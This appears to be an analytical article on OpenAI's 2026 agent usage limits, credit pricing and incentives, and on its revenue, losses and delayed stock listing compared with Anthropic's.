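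### How OpenAI counts agent use

Chat limits are mostly caps on the number of messages. Work and Codex share an allowance that doesn't correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks, and ChatGPT's tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint can draw on it too. Larger files, longer answers, more steps and more capable models use up the allowance faster.

Plus subscribers have one usage limit for each five-hour window and another for the whole week. A window starts with the first message they send after the previous one ends. OpenAI's guide to using GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex estimates that one window allows 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 to GPT-6.1 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. These estimates are for tasks on the user's own computer, and cloud tasks may use more of the limit. According to Morph, OpenAI publishes no numbers for the weekly limit.

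On personal plans, Fast mode normally uses up the allowance 2.5 times as quickly, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Ultrafast, the main attraction of the $500 plan, uses it up eight times as quickly with GPT-6 Astra.

Credits pay for work beyond the allowance, and their cost is easier to calculate. In April, OpenAI began moving Codex from average prices per message to prices per token, according to its *Codex Pricing*. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's rate card for organisations charges 50 credits per million new input tokens, 2.5 credits per million input tokens for which the model can reuse earlier calculations, and 250 credits per million output tokens.

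If an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads a million old ones and writes 10,000, the task uses 10 credits: 5 for the new tokens, 2.5 for the old ones and 2.5 for the writing. Morph values a credit at 4 cents, so the task costs 40 cents. The same tokens would cost $2.50 with GPT-6 Astra and about 2.5 cents with GPT-6 Luna. The token counts are invented, but the 10-credit total is realistic. OpenAI says a typical Codex task uses between 2 and 15 credits with GPT-6.2 Sol, which has the same rates as GPT-6.1 Sol.

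### When the allowance runs out

A Plus or Pro subscriber who reaches a limit can wait, or use a saved reset if OpenAI has given them one. Some can also buy a reset, which refreshes the five-hour and weekly allowances immediately, or buy credits. A limited group of Free and Go users can buy credits too.

If the account already holds credits, ChatGPT can start spending them without asking, even though it asks the user to approve every purchase from a shop. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step.

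Automatic reload can buy more credits when the balance falls below a minimum. In OpenAI's example, a user with 40 credits sets a minimum of 100 and a target of 500, and ChatGPT may immediately buy 460 credits, for about $18 at 4 cents each. Users can set a monthly maximum for these purchases, which seems wise for anyone who leaves an agent running overnight. Most credits expire after 12 months.

On the Business plan, staff who use up their allowance can continue with credits from a shared pool if their employer has bought any. Enterprise customers on credit contracts have no fixed limits, and other Enterprise customers pay negotiated dollar rates per token. Enterprise administrators can set spending limits for the whole workspace, a group or one person. An employee who needs more can send a request describing the project and the reason, according to OpenAI's July launch post.

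### Why the limits annoy people

An agent's allowance is much harder to plan around than a set number of chat messages, because OpenAI's own estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol varies more than tenfold. A request to summarise a client's complaints might involve three emails or three hundred, and the user may not know which until the agent has read them.

The older ChatGPT Agent cost a flat 30 credits per message, a price the rate card still lists although OpenAI has withdrawn the product. A business could therefore know the price before it sent a request, whereas with Work it finds out afterwards.

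OpenAI says a task counts toward the allowance even if the agent gets it wrong or doesn't finish. The manager whose agent used the wrong budget would have to use more of the allowance to correct the report. Users can look up which conversations used the most credits, but on personal plans OpenAI's support staff won't investigate why someone reached a limit sooner than expected.

After the July redesign, a business consultant complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Feedback new codex + chatGPT app integration*, that it was unclear which activities used ChatGPT's limits, Codex's limits or shared credits. The consultant asked OpenAI to show this before a task begins. Another customer, in *Business workspace blocked "out of credits" after ~13 Codex turns*, reported that the dashboard showed no credits and no tokens. That looks more like a fault than a confusing rule, but the complicated rules make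 the two hard to tell apart.

OpenAI has since begun testing a single allowance for Chat and Work. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*, some Pro subscribers had it first, and it was reportedly due to reach the Plus, Pro and Business plans in December. A shared allowance makes sense if OpenAI is going to merge the Chat and Work tabs, but using an agent for a long spreadsheet task could leave someone with fewer ordinary questions. The headline of TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* quotes one person's strong objection. Another TechRadar headline, *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, is about Plus users and their new limits. Using a quarter of an allowance in seven minutes would surprise most people used to chat, but the headlines don't show how common these experiences are.

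On 29 September, OpenAI announced that it would halve the usage included in the $200 Pro plan from 30 October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. It launched the $500 plan the same day, and Forlini thought OpenAI was pushing heavy users towards the new plan. After a backlash from subscribers, OpenAI cancelled the cut the day before it was due to take effect. It also doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans, but Plus subscribers got no increase.

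### Do longer tasks earn OpenAI more?

In August, TechCrunch reported that agents that work longer use more tokens and therefore make OpenAI more profit per user. The profit increases only if someone pays for the extra tokens.

The 40 cents given above is the price of the task, and OpenAI doesn't publish what the computing costs. The table uses an assumed cost of 20 cents, half the price, to compare a $20 subscription that covers every task with a contract that charges 40 cents per task.

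| Tasks in a month | Assumed computing cost | Left from a $20 flat fee | Left when the customer pays per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 | $18 | $2 |
| 100 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| 200 | $40 | Loss of $20 | $40 |

With a flat fee, OpenAI makes the most from subscribers who hardly use the agent, because each extra task costs the company 20 cents. With metered use, it earns 20 cents on each extra task. A different computing cost would change the level of use at which the flat fee stops being profitable, but extra use under that fee would still cost OpenAI money.

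The real plans combine the two. If the $20 allowance covered 75 of these tasks and the subscriber bought credits for another 125, OpenAI would collect $70 and spend $40 on computing. OpenAI can therefore earn more from a consumer when an agent runs longer, but mainly if the agent uses up the allowance and the consumer then buys credits or a more expensive plan. If the consumer waits for the weekly reset instead, OpenAI earns nothing extra.

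Sottiaux gave TechCrunch a different explanation of why people pay, saying that if ChatGPT creates more value for them, they will be willing to pay for part of it, and $20 a month will seem an easy decision. This is a good reason to expect more subscribers, but it doesn't mean that each one will be more profitable.

The claim that agents bring in more money than chat is strongest for businesses, though an agent's task doesn't necessarily cost more than a chat message. On the rate card, a Chat message that uses GPT-6.2 Sol's reasoning costs 10 credits, within the range for a typical Codex task. Agents bring in more because people can give them so much to do. OpenAI says Codex costs an average of about $100 to $200 per developer each month, which would pay for 250 to 500 tasks at 40 cents each. About 1.3 million developers at $150 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year, the same as 10 million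 new Plus subscribers.

Cheaper models affect flat-fee customers and those who pay by the token differently. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI began in November to send some of dots' tasks to models that need less computing than GPT-6 Astra. It said GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks. When customers pay a flat fee, OpenAI keeps the savings, which helped it include dots in a $20 plan. A business that pays by the token gets a smaller bill for the same work, so OpenAI earns less unless the business gives its agents more work.

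Flat fees and metered pricing also both give OpenAI a reason to serve customers less well. Under a flat fee, it saves money by choosing a weaker model. Under metered pricing, it earns more when an agent uses more steps than it needs. Businesses can at least compare their bills with Anthropic's, but consumers whose default model changes may notice only that the work is slightly worse.

### Advertising and partner fees

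OpenAI can also earn money from people who never subscribe, through advertising. The annualised advertising revenue it had reached by the spring would be only about 0.2% of the current total, though it has probably grown since then. OpenAI now offers businesses a test version of an Ads Manager for creating and running campaigns. In October it also let shoppers save products and see how clothes might look on them, which makes ChatGPT more attractive to shoppers and therefore to advertisers.

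For now, OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases. It also earns no direct fee when subscribers use their allowance in partners' apps, though this may lead heavy users to buy credits. Users must agree separately before a partner's app can spend those credits.

Advertising is harder to combine with agents than with chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about televisions may see an advertisement beside the answer, recognise it and ignore it. If a dot compares televisions overnight and recommends one in the morning, there are fewer chances to show its owner an advertisement. Influence over the recommendation would be more valuable to sell, which is close to Battelle's worry about agents that serve advertisers.

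Commissions could create the same problem. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well. One costs $180 and pays OpenAI nothing, while the other costs $200 and pays a 10% commission. If the agent books the second, OpenAI earns $20 and the traveller pays $20 more, probably without knowing about the cheaper one. Asking the traveller to approve the booking wouldn't help much, because $200 may look reasonable.

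Subscriptions give OpenAI a good reason not to steer users toward bookings that pay it a commission. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. At a 5% commission, the same person would have to spend $4,800 through the agent to bring in as much, so OpenAI would be foolish to risk losing the subscription over a hotel booking. The conflict of interest would be much stronger if OpenAI made dots free and funded them with advertising or commissions, because free users have no subscription to cancel. OpenAI may eventually do this, since Altman hopes to reach billions of people and most of ChatGPT's users have never paid for it.

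## Revenue, losses and the planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI planned to list its shares on a stock market before the end of the year. By early December it had postponed the listing to 2027. Its quarterly revenue had grown by almost half in the meantime, but its costs were still more than twice its revenue.

### What investors look for

A private company can largely choose which figures outsiders see. Listing in the US makes it much harder to hide a product that loses money, because the company has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, as part of a registration document called an S-1, and then report its results every quarter.

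Before Anthropic's accounts became public, an analyst's main concern in Morningstar's interview *How Anthropic makes money* was gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. The analyst also wanted to know how many customers paid, how much use they had committed to by contract, whether they spent more over time, and how much revenue came from the largest customers.

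In the previous section's example, a task that sells for 40 cents and costs 20 cents to run has a gross margin of 50%. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so turning more of them into subscribers would improve several of the analyst's measures. Agents also give customers, especially businesses that pay by the token, a reason to spend more each year.

### OpenAI's position in June

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. On Monday 8 June, the day after Criddle's report in the Financial Times, OpenAI announced that it had "recently" submitted a confidential S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It did so because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins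 Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026).

OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June but did not say when it had filed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s planned ‘superapp’ gets closer as one employee says ‘chat is dead’* (2026), published the day before, dated the filing to May and forecast a listing before the end of the summer. OpenAI's "recently" could well mean May, but the company did not confirm that.

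A confidential filing lets the SEC comment on a draft before the public sees it, without committing the company to anything. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must make its drafts public at least 15 days before the road show, a series of meetings where it presents the shares to investors.

Anthropic had announced its own confidential filing a week earlier, on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so OpenAI was behind a younger rival that wanted money from many of the same investors.

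### Did the listing drive the redesign?

Criddle presented the overhaul as preparation for the listing. SiliconANGLE called it a "packaging and revenue play" and said a good story about a platform might help OpenAI justify a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

OpenAI needed to convince investors that it could keep growing. Its revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year at that pace, so investors were valuing the company at roughly 32 times its yearly revenue. That valuation made sense only if they expected revenue to grow enormously. Such growth is easier to imagine from an agent that companies pay for by the token than from a chatbot that most people use for free.

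The alternative explanation is that OpenAI would have built much the same product even if it had not planned a listing. Its models had become better at long tasks, Codex was growing quickly, and Anthropic was winning business customers. OpenAI had also tried to interest ChatGPT's users in agents in 2025, when a listing was further away.

In the Financial Times report, Jenny Xiao of the venture capital firm Leonis Capital described OpenAI and Anthropic as converging. The two companies are preparing to sell shares in the same year and might be copying whatever investors like, or they might be building similar products because their models can do similar things.

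OpenAI confirmed in March that it planned to merge ChatGPT and Codex, at least a month before it filed for the listing if SiliconANGLE is right that it filed in May. However, companies start preparing for a listing long before they file. OpenAI also promoted the super-app in a funding announcement that March, so investors were part of the audience from early on.

The postponement of the listing is a better test of whether OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT mainly to impress investors in 2026. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. If impressing investors had been the main motive, OpenAI could have slowed down then. Instead it launched dots in September and ChatGPT Wallet in November, and began preparing to merge the Chat and Work tabs.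 This counts somewhat against the listing as the main motive, although OpenAI still had plenty of reason to keep improving ChatGPT if it hoped to list in 2027.

The most likely account is that Codex and Anthropic determined the direction of the redesign, while the planned listing added urgency. The listing might help explain why OpenAI released a desktop app in July that it had to rearrange a week later, though competition could also explain that. Dated internal documents would make the listing's role clearer, particularly if they showed when OpenAI began preparing to list and whether that changed the launch date or the order of features.

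### Revenue and losses since June

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, reaching nearly three times its level a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compiles these figures from documents and people cited by several news organisations. The costs in the table are revenue plus the loss.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
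|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Costs, on the same basis | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | About $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs by $4.1 billion, so it lost more in total but less on each dollar of revenue. If costs had stayed at the third quarter's level, the company would have needed to more than double its revenue to break even.

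"Adjusted" means the company leaves out some expenses. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI left out the shares and options it gives employees, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including them brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it gives them part of the company, so investors have good reason to count it as an expense.

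A company's operating loss also differs from the cash it uses. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expected to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A person familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, so OpenAI probably doesn't need a listing to survive 2027.

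### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

In September, several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion on 8 October. The higher figure came from information given to investors to help them compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts sales through partners differently.

In an example from Mills, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules, and the choice depends partly on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service.

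Suppose the cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale and the AI company spends $60 on computing. If the AI company counts the full sale, it reports $100 of revenue, $80 of expenses and $20 of profit, a margin of 20%. If it counts only its share, it reports $80 of revenue, $60 of expenses and the same $20 of profit, a margin of 25%. Counting the full sale makes the company look larger but less profitable per dollar of revenue.

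The correction was still embarrassing. In *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore (2026) wrote that people took it as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders claimed. The accounting doesn't support that interpretation, but anyone who compared the $70 billion with OpenAI's earlier totals would have seen growth that had not happened.

Annualised revenue is a loose measure even when companies count sales in the same way, because the recent period they extend to a year may be a quarter, a month or even a day. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds subscription income to a projection of customers' future use of its products, based on recent use. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. If Landymore is right, a few busy weeks of agent use could raise the figure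 considerably, even though businesses that pay by the token can cut back whenever they like.

OpenAI could have revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year, and still end the quarter with annualised revenue of $50 billion, because its monthly revenue rose between July and September.

### Two flat months

OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its own expectations, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. That implies OpenAI had expected more than $60 billion. Quarterly revenue can still grow while the annualised figure is flat, because $50 billion a year amounts to $12.5 billion over three months, 25% more than OpenAI took in from July to September.

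The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that can't be the whole explanation because the model only reached ChatGPT Work on 17 November. OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it spent much of the autumn without the new top model it had planned. Landymore reports that insiders also blamed customers' failure to increase their spending. Cheaper models may have contributed to this.

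OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing", that its advertising business was expanding quickly and that its annualised enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. This is compatible with two flat months, because the third quarter ended in September.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts are much easier to examine. The company published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later.

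| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating loss including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |

The companies grew at about the same rate, but Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% in the previous quarter, while OpenAI's had sped up.

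Different accounting methods explain much of the revenue gap. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue in the same proportion as $50 billion to $70 billion, the total would be about $14 billion, only $3 billion less than Anthropic's. This is a rough estimate, since the share of sales through partners may have changed during the quarter. The method doesn't affect losses, where Anthropic does far better.

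Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of its business. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months.

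Anthropic's main financial risk is its future computing costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $630 billion in computing contracts. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or about $441 billion, which equals six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its margin had already fallen. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

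CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50 on 19 November. On 4 December they were still trading 45% above the offer price.

This helps OpenAI by showing that investors will pay a lot for shares in an AI company. It also lets investors compare the two companies, and they may ask why OpenAI loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue when the other nearly breaks even.

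### Where OpenAI's listing stands

As of early December, OpenAI had not published a prospectus. Brockman said at a conference on 4 November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The 15-day rule leaves almost no time for a listing in 2026, because even if OpenAI filed publicly on 5 December, the road show could not start until 20 December. So either Criddle's report was wrong about the year or OpenAI changed its plans.

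Meanwhile, the company is raising money privately. In November it was completing a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had received the first $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. That valuation is almost 50% above June's. But the Financial Times reported in early December that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering both the valuation and its target. Private investors seem to have become more cautious, which could be a reason for OpenAI to wait for better results before going public.

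### What the totals can't measure

The redesign's effect on the strong third quarter is hard to separate from that of other changes. ChatGPT Work came out on 9 July and dots launched the day before the quarter ended, but OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to the public on the same day as Work, and GPT-6 in September. Bloomberg attributed the company's momentum to new models, large price cuts and the greater focus on agents, without saying how much each contributed. Crediting Work with the growth from July to September would also leave unexplained why revenue stopped growing just after dots launched.

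Most of the growth probably came from businesses. Brockman said in November that they now supplied more than half of revenue, so OpenAI had reached its year-end target early. If businesses supplied 40% of revenue in the second quarter, they paid about $2.7 billion. If that doubled to $5.4 billion, the increase would account for roughly four-fifths of the quarter's growth. By this estimate, consumers who subscribed after trying an agent would have contributed fairly little of the growth.

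Even business revenue is a poor measure of the redesign's success, because part of OpenAI's growth came from companies that use its models in their own software and may never open ChatGPT. OpenAI's total revenue also includes advertising, which depends on people continuing to chat. The company put its annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion in August, or about 2% of its total.

The losses are just as hard to interpret, because a single operating loss reflects all of OpenAI's costs, including training future models, answering free users' questions and running agents for subscribers. ChatGPT Work could make money on every task while the company as a whole lost billions on research, or it could lose money that other products made up for.

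A prospectus could help if it separated revenue from consumer subscriptions, extra credits, business contracts, advertising and sales to software developers. Figures on how many free users subscribed after trying Work, and how many were still paying six months later, would be even more useful. Suppose 3% of the free users who tried the agent in July had subscribed by October, compared with 2% of similar users who had not tried it. If the two groups were in fact similar, the agent might account for one new subscriber per hundred people who tried it. OpenAI would also have to show that these subscribers paid more than their agents cost to run.

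OpenAI might not publish that much. Anthropic reports in its prospectus that 11,900 businesses each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. But as Sacra points out, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing doesn't reveal a gross margin, because its spending on computing covers more than serving customers. OpenAI could choose equally broad measures, which would show investors whether the company was getting closer to a profit but not whether ChatGPT's agents were the reason.
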